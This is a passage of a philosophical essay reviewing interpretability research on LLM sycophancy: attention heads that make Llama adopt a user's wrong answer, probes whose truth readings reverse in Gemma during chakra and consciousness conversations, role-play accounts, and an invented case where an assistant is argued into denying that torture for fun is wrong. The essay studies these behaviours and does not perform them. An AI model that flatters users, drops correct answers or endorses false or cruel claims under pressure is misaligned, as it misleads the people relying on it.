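| Plain | Nothing | D | D, which is helium |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | D | B, which is hydrogen |
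| Label-swapped | Nothing | B | B, which is helium |

The label-swapped prompt is a control. It changes Llama's answer from D to B, as the user's opinion does, but here B is correct. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly however they swapped the options' labels or texts, so that a habit of choosing a certain letter wouldn't be mistaken for knowledge. On 32.8% of these questions, Llama switched to at least one of the three wrong answers when the user stated it.

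The main method was activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations at some layer, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the model now gives the answer from the first run, the activations at that layer carried whatever made the two answers differ.

To measure partial effects, Chen and colleagues used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Take some invented scores. After the plain prompt, D scores 8 and B scores 3, so D leads by 5. After the opinion prompt, D scores 4 and B scores 7, so D's lead is −3. Now the researcher patches activations from the plain run into one layer of the opinion run, and D scores 6 and B scores 5, a lead of 1. The patch has moved the lead by 4 out of a possible 8. This fraction is the normalised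 logit difference:

(lead after patching − lead in the opinion run) ÷ (lead in the plain run − lead in the opinion run) = (1 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference from the plain run. In this example, 0.5 is enough to make the model answer D again.

Chen and colleagues patched the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its reply. When they moved activations from the plain run into the label-swapped run, the patch had no effect up to layer 16, but its effect jumped at layer 17. Llama had not selected a letter before that layer. When they moved the same activations into the opinion run, the effect began to rise at about layer 12. So the information that would lead Llama to the wrong answer was present several layers before it selected an answer.

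They then patched attention heads one by one. From layer 17 on, the same heads mattered whether the answer had changed because of an opinion or because of swapped labels, and probes on these heads could read whichever answer Llama was about to give. Chen and colleagues call them answer retrieval heads. In the earlier layers they found a few heads that mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes on these "opinion heads" could read the answer the user favoured, but did much worse at reading the correct one.

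When Chen and colleagues replaced the output of just four opinion heads with their output from the plain run, Llama's share of wrong answers fell to 13.5% on questions where it had always given way. Switching off a single head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6. In the other two models, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

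The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the choice itself. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it. Chen and colleagues also transplanted the output of an opinion head into an unrelated question. This raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as transplanting the output of a retrieval head did. A pointer would have this weaker effect because it refers to nothing in particular outside its original context.

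### A right answer that never forms

When a user disagrees with the correct answer, Llama already selects the wrong option during retrieval. We imagine that people who knowingly say something false to please someone have the true answer in mind and hold it back. If Llama did the same, we would expect the right answer to appear first in its activations and then be replaced by the user's.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had already seen signs of this in the same model. They read the activations at each layer as though it were the last, to see which answer the model would choose if it stopped there. In the first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear advantage. After a plain prompt, a preference for the correct answer grew between about layers 16 and 19. When the prompt included the user's opinion, a preference for the user's answer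 grew instead, and the model never strongly preferred the correct one. These results suggest that the model doesn't find the truth and then override it, as the paper's title implies, but fails to find it in the first place. The method can only detect information that already has the form of an answer, which explains why Wang and colleagues saw the two runs separate later than layer 12, where Chen and colleagues found the first trace of the opinion.

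Someone who favours compliance can reply that the right answer may still be marked elsewhere. On Chen and colleagues' account, Llama normally retrieves its answer from the token of the correct option, and they don't show that this token loses its mark when the retrieval heads attend to another option's token. But if the mark remains, Llama is failing to use information it has, which is more like the failed access that Moore and Botterill describe in people than like hiding an answer. This reading also meets the demand for independent evidence, since Llama gives the right answer to the plain prompt and usually gives it again when the opinion heads are disabled.

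The error reading also has a problem, because a believer who learns from what others say should care whether the speaker is an expert. Wang and colleagues tested seven small models and found that agreement hardly changed when the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. It rose by 13.6% on average when the opinion was phrased as "I believe" rather than "they believe", although the pronoun has no bearing on who is right. This looks more like deference to the person in the conversation than learning from testimony.

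But training to please users can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base model from which Meta made this version of Llama. A base model has no user, so they stated the wrong answer as a bare assertion. Seven of the ten most important opinion heads were already there. Further training more than doubled the effect of the strongest ones and left the retrieval heads unchanged. The mechanism may start as a habit of continuing a text consistently with what it has already asserted, which is usually a good way to predict text and is neither a belief about hydrogen nor a wish to please. Training as an assistant may then strengthen that habit.

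These models all answered immediately, but models that reason in writing first can reason their way to a wrong answer. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four small reasoning models and kept only questions that a model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. To find sentences in the reasoning that committed the model to the user's mistake, he restarted the reasoning twenty times with the sentence and twenty times without it. In one example, the question was what happens where tectonic plates meet. The model's reasoning favoured earthquakes and volcanoes until it mentioned the tsunami that had destroyed the village of the user's grandmother, and then it leaned towards the user's answer, tidal waves.

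In one of the models, 41% of such sentences gave a plausible but false justification, and only 6% prioritized supporting the user over answering correctly. Duszenko also found that the agreement builds up as the model writes and isn't determined by the prompt. This is closer to error than anything in the one-letter experiments, because the model writes down reasons and then uses them to reach the false answer. The model may still have written those reasons for the user's sake, as the example of the grandmother's village suggests.

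### What "Are you sure?" does

Chen and colleagues also had the user object after Llama had answered correctly. When the user named another answer, Llama relied mostly on the same opinion heads as before. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without naming another answer, only four of the ten most important heads were the same. Some of the new heads played no part in yielding to a named answer. Probes could detect the correct answer in several of them after the user's objection, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer, which allows Llama to give a different one.

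The idea that the model knows the right answer and drops it fits better here. The attention heads that cause the model to change its answer still encode the right one as it does so, and steering away from the right answer requires keeping track of it.

But every question in this part of the experiment began with a correct reply from Llama, so the probes can't distinguish "this is true" from "this is what the model said a moment ago". People who honestly change their minds also have to know which answer they are giving up. Some of Pokharel and Agrawal's results suggest that the probes may be detecting only the earlier answer. When a model's first answer was wrong and it changed that answer after an objection without content, the new answer was right in about 40% to 45% of cases. A model choosing at random among the remaining options would do about as well, with one chance in three if there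 were four options and one in two if there were three. The objection seems to make models abandon their previous answer whether or not it was correct.

One could check this by repeating the probe on questions that Llama first gets wrong. If the suppressing heads then carried the right answer, they would be tracking which answer is correct, whereas if they carried Llama's earlier mistake, they would only be marking the answer to retract.

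In another setting, the model didn't keep the correct answer intact when its reasoning was suppressed. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) put a model under pressure from several other models that agreed on a wrong answer, and found that the pressure worked mainly by suppressing features of the model's ordinary reasoning. Interventions on the model raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 and 10.5 percentage points in the two cases the paper reports. The rest of the probability they freed went to other wrong answers.

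*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey 2026) defends the opposite view. Pandey patched attention heads on prompts where models agreed with a user's mistake and on prompts where they lied. In three models with up to 8 billion weights, the heads that mattered most for one behavior also tended to matter for the other. This overlap may seem to show that a sycophantic model knows the user is wrong. Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found his heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably reflect whether a claim is true rather than whether the user holds it. They add that earlier work seldom separated heads that carry an opinion from heads that output an answer. A sycophantic reply and a lie both end in a false answer, so they should share some heads even if the model knows the truth only when it lies. We also can't call the sycophantic reply a lie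 unless we already know that it contradicts what the model believes.

### Three ways of going along

The two kinds of objection differ visibly in what the user wrote. It would be more striking if similar replies came from different states of the model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for such states in Gemma-2-9B-it, a small model from Google. They wrote 948 situations that put some social pressure on the model to agree, and ran each one under four sets of instructions. Three of these gave the model a character: one warm and keen on harmony, one that flattered to win approval, and one anxious to avoid conflict. The fourth was neutral.

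Another language model then classified the replies by the instructions that had produced them. It chose correctly among five categories 57.8% of the time. It recognised flattery in 72% of cases but conflict avoidance in only 18.7%, which is no better than guessing. Linear probes on Gemma's activations distinguished the conditions perfectly from layer 14 on.

This comparison favors the probes because Jain and colleagues defined the three modes themselves and wrote the instructions that produced them. A probe could score 100% by detecting which instructions were at the top of the prompt. They therefore also tested situations without any character, in which only the kind of pressure differed, and at layer 18 the probes were still right 96.7% of the time. But flattering and threatening situations are also worded differently. Jain and colleagues accept that the probes may be picking up regularities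 in the wording and that their names for the modes are only convenient labels.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether Gemma uses what the probes detect. When they added the flattery directions to the activations of a neutral run, they reproduced 98% of the change that the flattering character made, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. When they removed the directions from runs with a character, the output changed by less than 7%, so Gemma can evidently produce the same behaviour without them. Even if the modes are real, they are all ways of going along with someone, so telling them apart would not show whether a given reply was compliance or error.

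### What a mechanism can settle

Llama may have answered "B" because helium now carries that label, because the user pointed to option B, or because an objection led it to drop D. The answer alone doesn't show which, but Chen and colleagues' experiments show that researchers can tell these causes apart by intervening on the model. The causes should also make a difference to what the model would do. With its opinion heads switched off, Llama mostly gives the right answer even if the user names a wrong one, but we would expect less of a change after "Are you sure?", which depends largely on other heads. Interpretationists can accept all of this, since they count what a system would do in other conditions as part of the pattern. So it can't be true in general that a model which gives way is in no definite state, or that no one could find out what state it is in.

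Even a full account of the causes wouldn't settle what Llama believes. A complete diagram of its activity when it yields to a user's opinion might show the correct option still marked as right while the retrieval heads fetch the wrong one. A representationalist could call the mark a belief that Llama failed to use, or could say that only the retrieved answer counts as a belief because only it affects what Llama does. A dispositionalist would look at how easily Llama gives either answer and might call it an in-between case. They would all agree about what each attention head does. It would help to know which of these states Llama relies on when it draws conclusions and makes plans, but an experiment in which it only has to produce a letter can't tell us that. We would also need criteria for when an internal representation is enough like a belief to count as one.

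The same mechanisms also may not be at work in the systems most people use. Chen and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and they note that nobody has tested whether the mechanisms hold in larger ones. Even among these three, Gemma changed its answer after "Are you sure?" so rarely that they had only 12 examples and left it out of that analysis.

Applying results about facts, such as those on helium, to moral claims, such as those on torture, is riskier still. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model gave in on a fact, then tested them on conversations where it gave up a neutral stance to endorse the user's opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes' score in a version of Gemma with 12 billion weights fell only from 0.98 on facts to 0.91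 on opinions, and a direction that made the model more sycophantic about facts did the same for opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Llama, the model in which researchers have traced yielding on facts most closely, may therefore yield on opinions in a different way. A claim such as "torture for fun is wrong" fits neither category, since it is not the kind of fact one looks up and the chatbot was never neutral about it.

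## A conversation that reverses what the model represents as true

A representationalist hopes to tell whether a model has changed its belief or only adopted a persona by checking whether what it internally represents as true has flipped along with what it says. Researchers at Google DeepMind have found conversations in which such a representation flips, yet they think the model is playing a role.

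### A probe that survives opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used truth probes to follow Google's Gemma 3 through whole conversations. They ran most experiments on the largest version, a chat-trained model with 27 billion weights.

The researchers needed questions that a probe couldn't get right by detecting the word "yes". A language model wrote yes/no questions on each topic and rewrote every question so that the opposite answer was correct. The researchers then threw out the ambiguous ones by hand. Some questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum or whether Gemma is a large language model, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation.

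The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. This shows how Gemma represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, using general questions with no earlier conversation. The probe defines a "factuality" direction in the activations, and the further an answer lies along it, the more strongly the probe classes that answer as factual.

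A short script was enough to reverse the direction. In it, a user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the assistant deliberately answers two simple questions wrong. After this script, wrong answers to new science questions lay further along the direction than right ones. Lampinen and colleagues found an "ethics" direction in the same way, using yes/no questions about ethics, and it also reversed.

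Opposite day presumably didn't change Gemma's view of physics. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked whichever answer the model treated as the right thing to say, which is usually the true answer because developers train chatbots to be factual. They therefore trained a more robust probe on general questions both with and without the opposite-day script, always labelling the true answer as factual. This probe has to classify "No, sound can't travel through a vacuum" as factual even when Gemma is about to say that it can.

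To summarise the readings they used a margin score. Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ as the factual answer and a⁻ as the other one:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose a model is asked two questions about chakras, the energy centres of the body in some Indian religious traditions. The first is whether surgeons can see chakras. At the start of a conversation, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, a difference of 5. The second is whether anatomy textbooks leave chakras out. "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores −1, a difference of 3, so the margin, which is the sum of the differences, is 8. By the end of the conversation, "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2 on the first question, while "Yes" scores −2 and "No" scores 2 on the second. The differences are now −3 and −4, and the margin is −7. A negative margin means that, on balance, the wrong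 answers score higher than the right ones. Because the margin is a sum, a few large reversals can turn it negative even if most answers' scores stay the same.

### Chakras reversed and physics intact

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, which Shanahan and Singler had published in 2024, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the assistant begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed clearly positive while the margin for questions about the topic turned negative. Gemma's own answers changed too, as the share of correct answers shows:

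| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite-day script | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What Gemma is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

A model that had merely become agreeable and said "yes" to every question would score about 50%, because "yes" is the right answer to about half of them. To score 0%, Gemma had to answer every question as a consistent believer in chakras would.

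The consciousness result is less clear. These percentages require at least 22 questions. If there were exactly 22, Gemma got 19 right before the conversation and 8 after it. Someone tossing a coin would get 8 or fewer right about one time in seven, so Gemma's answers alone could reflect confusion as easily as reversal. The negative margin is better evidence of reversal. The correct answers are also debatable. The researchers count "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?", which asks whether the model has subjective experiences, but some philosophers would say that nobody knows.

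The reversal was similar when the researchers had Gemma itself write the assistant's lines in the consciousness conversation, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could. It appeared in nearly all layers from about a third of the way through the model, where factuality first becomes readable. The effect was somewhat weaker in the version of Gemma with 12 billion weights, and there was little change in the one with 4 billion. The researchers also tried Qwen3 14B, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in a fresh conversation, so they repeated only the opposite-day experiment with it. The evidence that an ordinary conversation can reverse the mark therefore comes from one family of models.

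In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. When Gemma processed this debate, its marks for the consciousness questions swung back and forth after a few turns, depending on which side it was playing. Fiction moved the marks far less than the conversations did. They hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model named Gemma.

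None of these later experiments tracked the ethics direction. Lampinen and colleagues write that what a model represents as ethical early in a conversation may later flip, but they showed this only for the opposite-day script, using a kind of probe they themselves distrusted. This is a serious gap for the torture exchange, because none of these experiments showed that a moral argument can reverse a representation of right and wrong that holds when the model is openly pretending.

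### Role-play all the way down

The role-play account comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). If a base model's prompt begins by describing a helpful assistant, a plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say. The conversation then adds to this description and can overwrite it, so a user may draw the model into a role its developers never intended.

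They think the comparison with an actor is misleading in one respect, because an actor studies a particular character in advance. A language model is more like an improviser who keeps several characters open at once and narrows them down line by line. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object can answer consistently without having picked one. If the player gives up and regenerates the last reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of which fit its earlier answers. So there was no fact about which object it had in mind. If a model's opinions worked like this, there might also be no fact about what it believed on the first turn.

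Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has no true voice behind its characters and is "role-play all the way down". Its characters can still differ in sincerity. Suppose a model's weights were frozen before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model says that France are the champions. It is playing an honest character with outdated information, so it says something false "in good faith". A model playing a dishonest car dealer would be deceiving its customers.

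They also explain how to tell these cases apart. If a model is making things up, its answers will vary widely when regenerated, whereas if it speaks in good faith they will stay much the same. A model playing a deceiver may also give consistent answers within one conversation, but they will change in other conversations, because a deceiver has to adapt to what each listener knows. Suppose we regenerated the chatbot's fifth-turn answer a hundred times. If it denied every time that torture for fun is wrong, and went on denying it to people with other views, we could say that the character sincerely believes this, but we still wouldn't know whether anything besides the character does.

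Murray Shanahan is also an author of the Gemma paper, which attributes the reversals to role-play "rather than a more fundamental change in the models' knowledge or 'beliefs'". This could mean that Gemma still knows chakras aren't real while playing the role, as an actor would. It could also be read according to the 2023 account, which holds that the system that produces the characters has no beliefs of its own. In that case, Gemma had no belief about chakras for the conversation to change.

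The 2023 paper is about base models and says it is unclear how far its account holds after further training, which Gemma has had.

### Playing a believer and believing

We can usually tell when people are pretending because they act on their real beliefs as soon as something is at stake. An actor who drinks stage poison, for example, doesn't call an ambulance, because he believes the drink is harmless. If what a model internally represents as true changes whenever it takes on a role, we need some other evidence of what it would do outside the role.

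Sturgeon and colleagues looked for such signs in Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose truth readings hardly changed when a prompt cast it as a historical figure. They put into its mouth claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering a further question. They had adapted both tests from research on false facts that developers plant by training. They compared three kinds of training, and placed the truth readings on a scale where 0 is typical of statements the model marks as false and 1 of those it marks as true:

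| Training | Rise in truth reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample dialogues in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training a model on bad advice in one field can make it behave badly in general. The last row concerns a different set of falsehoods, and its 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them. The other two figures cover a wider set.

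Models trained on sample dialogues often withdrew a claim while staying in character. A model playing Darwin, for example, may drop the aether when challenged but still sound like Darwin, which suggests that it was voicing the claim without relying on it. It is much harder to say that a model is merely playing a believer when its internal representation of the claim's truth, its defence of the claim and its reasoning all change. But these don't always change together. Deeper training in character led models to defend claims slightly more often than bad advice did, although the internal representation shifted less than half as much.

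For Gemma, we have the mark and the yes/no answers but no comparable test of reasoning. The closest thing to a challenge was an exchange the researchers added after the chakra conversation. In it, the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the scripted assistant then criticises what it said. The marks moved substantially back towards the truth, but the margin didn't become positive again. We would expect a full recovery if Gemma had simply dropped a role, and little change if it had acquired a firm belief. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions also fell, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

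The fiction results are a problem for the role-play explanation, because telling a story about a conscious machine is also pretence, and it barely moved the marks. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the marks moved little when a prompt openly assigned a part. So open pretence seems to have little effect on a model's marks, much as it has little effect on a person's beliefs, and the marks reverse when the model is drawn into a conversation that isn't presented as pretence. Someone who thinks that Gemma's beliefs changed can take this as support. Lampinen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that marks move more when the conversation suggests that the model itself has played the role.

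They also argue that the reversal looks like role-play because it happens whether or not Gemma wrote the assistant's lines. This is weak evidence, because a model that treats the transcript as an accurate record of what it has said would form the same belief whoever wrote the lines. Similarly, a man who found a diary in his own handwriting might come to believe the opinions in it, even if he didn't remember having them.

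Their best evidence is the two-sided debate. On the standard Bayesian account, when a rational believer learns E, her new probability for a claim should equal the probability she previously gave it on the supposition that E was true, or P₁(claim) = P₀(claim | E). Both sides of the debate have nearly the same transcript as evidence, so a single believer who started from one set of probabilities should reach about the same view of machine consciousness at every turn. But Gemma's marks swing between opposite views. It is hard to see these swings as changes of mind unless Gemma is a very gullible believer that accepts whatever it has just read, or each debater counts as a separate believer.

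### What the probe may have found

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann wrote both of the papers that help most with interpreting the reversed direction. The first, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), explains why truth probes might still go wrong even if researchers also trained them on negated sentences. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, which rules out most of what we would like to know about, such as whether we are morally responsible for our choices. Among the remaining sentences, many properties coincide with truth. A probe may instead have learned to detect sentences that are true and commonly believed, sentences that are true or appear in textbooks, or sentences that a particular person believes.

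The last of these, that the direction tracks what the speaking character believes, could explain all of Gemma's results. With no earlier conversation, the speaker would be a well-informed assistant, whose beliefs match the truth. They would still match on opposite day, since someone who gives wrong answers as a game knows the right ones. The speaker in the chakra conversation believes in chakras but has no odd views about sound, and each side of the debate believes its own case. A storyteller doesn't believe that people live inside the sun. If this is right, the probe accurately measures a character's beliefs, and it was a mistake to expect it to show what the model believed apart from any character.

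Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and at least one finding suggests that it is too simple. *Not One Belief* (2026), a paper about what happens to a model's answers when a user speaks again, cites an experiment in which two models worked together and one model's assertions could shift the other's representation of whether a claim was true. As the paper describes it, what a model represents as true can depend on what another model tells it as well as on the role it plays.

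Other experiments also suggest that truth probes pick up more than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that these probes often fail when a prompt gives the model a persona that denies facts, although it studied only single-turn conversations. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier sentences often change a probe's reading of a statement even when they are irrelevant to its truth.

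Training a probe without labels does not reliably avoid the problem. Burns and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a direction on which a sentence and its negation receive probabilities that are far apart and add up to 1, as they should if the direction represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that other properties also meet these conditions. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. When they tried the method, its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, mostly because the probes had learned to detect the word "not". The method did better on Gemma in a fresh conversation, but after a long one it often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

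### Four standards for a belief

In their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They based the conditions partly on philosophical accounts of belief and partly on the practical need for representations that we can measure.

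A representation is accurate if it is mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model does so well. Gemma's direction meets this condition on general facts, even after the chakra conversation. Its errors about chakras don't disqualify it, since Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy on every subject, and a believer must be able to hold false beliefs. They compare the condition to Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language starts with whether there are chairs in the room and leaves monetary policy for later. The consciousness questions are more like monetary policy, so a reversal on them is little evidence for or against accuracy.

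To be coherent, the representation must, at least roughly, give a sentence and its negation opposite values, treat rephrasings alike and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". A probe that fails on negated sentences breaks this condition. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this failure in layers 4 to 10, but the probes recovered in the middle layers. Gemma's reversal is unlikely to be a fault of this kind, because it persists through the later layers and the questions come in versions with opposite answers. Gemma's 0% on the chakra questions also suggests coherence, though in its answers rather than in the probe's readings. It is less clear how its view of chakras fits with what it represents about anatomy, or how being a god fits with being a language model. After the chakra conversation, it correctly answered 63.3% of questions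 about what it is, so its picture of itself was probably muddled.

Coherence in this sense applies to a model's beliefs at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein consider whether those beliefs should also stay stable during a conversation, but leave the question open. So the swings in the debate don't violate any of their conditions, even if they would look absurd in a person.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work for every subject. The reversal can be described in two ways. One is that Gemma's code for truth has stayed the same, and it now represents chakras as real. The other is that its code for this subject has flipped, so it still represents chakras as unreal, but with the true answers at the opposite end of the scale. The first description fits the error reading, while the second fits compliance or a persona with an unchanged belief behind it.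 Herrmann and Levinstein discuss almost exactly the second possibility in a footnote. If a model stored truth along one dimension but flipped the direction for certain subjects, they would count this as a different way of decoding, and so as a failure of uniformity.

This is a reason to prefer the first description, but not a strong one. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it lets us read beliefs on subjects where we don't already know the answer, but a model need not store truth in a way that is convenient for us. It may not even use a single code. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that a model represents truth along many directions, some general and others specific to a subject. With better tools, we might also learn a rule for when the code reverses, and a method that included this rule would be uniform again. The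 two descriptions of Gemma resemble Quine's two translation manuals, and Gemma's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" fit both.

The condition of use could separate them. It requires the model to use the representation, as a person uses a belief, when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If we shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. Similarly, we could ask Gemma after the chakra conversation what a friend with chest pains should do, and test whether changing how true it represents "chakras control the heart" to be changes its advice.

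Nobody has done this with Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues read their marks only after the answer was in place, so the marks can't have caused it, and they acknowledge that they have no straightforward way to check whether the marks have any effect. In a separate experiment, they altered activations just before the answer, along a direction that predicts "yes". This made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras in a fresh conversation, but more likely to say "no" after the chakra conversation. One might expect this if the code had reversed, but the experiment showed no reversal for consciousness, and the researchers warn that activations before and after an answer may have quite different functions. Schouten and colleagues found some evidence that truth directions can matter in general. When they moved a premise along such a direction, the model's representation of a related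 conclusion tended to move as well.

So the reversed direction does fairly well on accuracy and shows some signs of coherence. Whether it is uniform depends on which description we choose, and we don't know whether Gemma uses it.

### A stable belief somewhere else

A realist, who thinks there is a fact about what Gemma believes, can reply that the experiment shows only that a probe failed. On this view, Gemma believed throughout that chakras aren't real, and the researchers were measuring something else. They had already seen one probe fail on opposite day. *Not One Belief* also cites Orgad and colleagues' finding that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

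This could be true, but finding that the right answers are still recoverable isn't enough to establish it. Anyone who knows that the chakra marks have reversed can read them backwards and get the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann explain the mistake with a forecaster who gets all his stock tips from an uncle who is always wrong. He predicts the opposite of whatever his uncle says, so his forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on his uncle's advice. But they aren't what his uncle believes, because the uncle buys shares according to his own bad predictions. A reversed reading of Gemma would be Gemma's belief only if Gemma used the information in that way.

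The realist could train a third probe on chakra conversations as well, with the true answers labelled as factual, and look for a direction that keeps separating true answers from false ones. Finding one wouldn't be enough, because with thousands of activations at each word and perhaps a few dozen questions, some direction will do this by chance. The direction would also have to work in new conversations on other subjects. Lampinen and colleagues used only a handful of conversations, since each needed its own set of questions. They also can't rule out that asking a question changed the role Gemma was playing.

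There is also a problem with the labels. On opposite day, it was reasonable to keep labeling the true answer as factual, because everyone agrees that such a game doesn't change what the player believes. Doing the same for the chakra conversation assumes that Gemma's belief didn't change, which is what the probe was meant to test. If Gemma had come to believe in chakras, these labels would train the probe to miss that belief. Researchers therefore have to decide on other grounds which conversations leave a model's beliefs unchanged before they can use a probe to identify those that don't.

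The realist's best course is therefore to test which representations affect what Gemma does. If someone found a direction that represented chakras as unreal throughout the conversation, and altering it changed Gemma's medical advice even while Gemma went on praising chakras, we would have good reason to say that Gemma had never believed what it said. If the advice depended instead on the direction that reversed during the conversation, it would be hard to deny that Gemma's belief had changed, whatever role had caused the change. One direction might also control what Gemma says about chakras while another controls its advice, in which case each description would be right about part of what Gemma does.

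## Two conversations with one assistant that end in opposite beliefs

One way to explain Gemma's swings in the two-sided debate was to count each debater as a separate believer. The same idea comes up with ordinary chatbots, because a company runs one model for many people at once.

In an invented case, Ruth and Owen open separate chats with the same assistant and ask whether torturing someone for fun is wrong. It tells both of them that it is. They then raise the same objections, but in different orders. By the fifth turn, the assistant has told Ruth that such torture is not wrong, but it still tells Owen that it is. It keeps to these answers for the rest of each chat. When they both show it a story about a man who torments a stranger for amusement, it finds nothing to blame him for in Ruth's chat but condemns him in Owen's.

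Within each chat, the assistant's words and judgments fit together well, but both chats are with the same assistant. If it has one mind, that mind both accepts and rejects a plain moral claim. If it doesn't, we have to say who or what holds each belief.

### The trained model and the conversation

The trained model, the obvious candidate for what holds these beliefs, can't have changed its mind, because the weights both chats rely on stayed the same while Ruth argued. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users are talking to something other than the model. Beckmann and Butlin list his reasons in *Where is the Mind?* (2026): a model is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit.

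The last reason is weaker on subjects where a model's answers hardly vary. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, mentions that Claude models support animal welfare across conversations, though he thinks such lasting preferences are rare. We could reasonably say that the model believes torture is wrong and that Ruth's chat was a lapse if 990 out of 1,000 chats like these ended as Owen's did, but not if only half did.

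The hardware is a worse candidate. A server in New York may process one turn of a chat and a server in Texas the next. Each server also handles many chats at once, so the same one may be generating replies to both Ruth and Owen.

Chalmers settles on the view that a user talks to a thread, which is a series of running copies of a model, each continuing the conversation from where the previous one stopped. On this view, Ruth and Owen are talking to two different threads.

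Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism to reach a similar view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, they look for whatever we can predict well by ascribing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The model as it runs in a single conversation passes this test, though the model as a whole does not. Goldstein and Lederman say the model in a conversation tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also takes on goals from the prompt. This might help us decide between the error and compliance readings. If the assistant in Ruth's chat wants above all to be honest, it probably believes what it told her. But the experiments on sycophancy give us reason to doubt that an assistant usually puts honesty first when a user pressures it.

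Beckmann and Butlin prefer what they call the virtual instance, one model running on one conversation. This differs from a thread only if the software switches models partway through. As a model writes, it stores activations for earlier tokens and uses them later, and these can include plans. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" became active before it wrote the first word. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it couldn't use the stored activations. It would have to process the text again and might choose another rhyme.

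Suppose the software had switched models just before Ruth's fifth turn. On Chalmers's view, one thread changed its mind about torture. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, a new mind read the transcript and gave the last answer, so nobody changed their mind. The new mind may be wrong, but it never held the correct belief that the user supposedly argued it out of.

### Personas and characters

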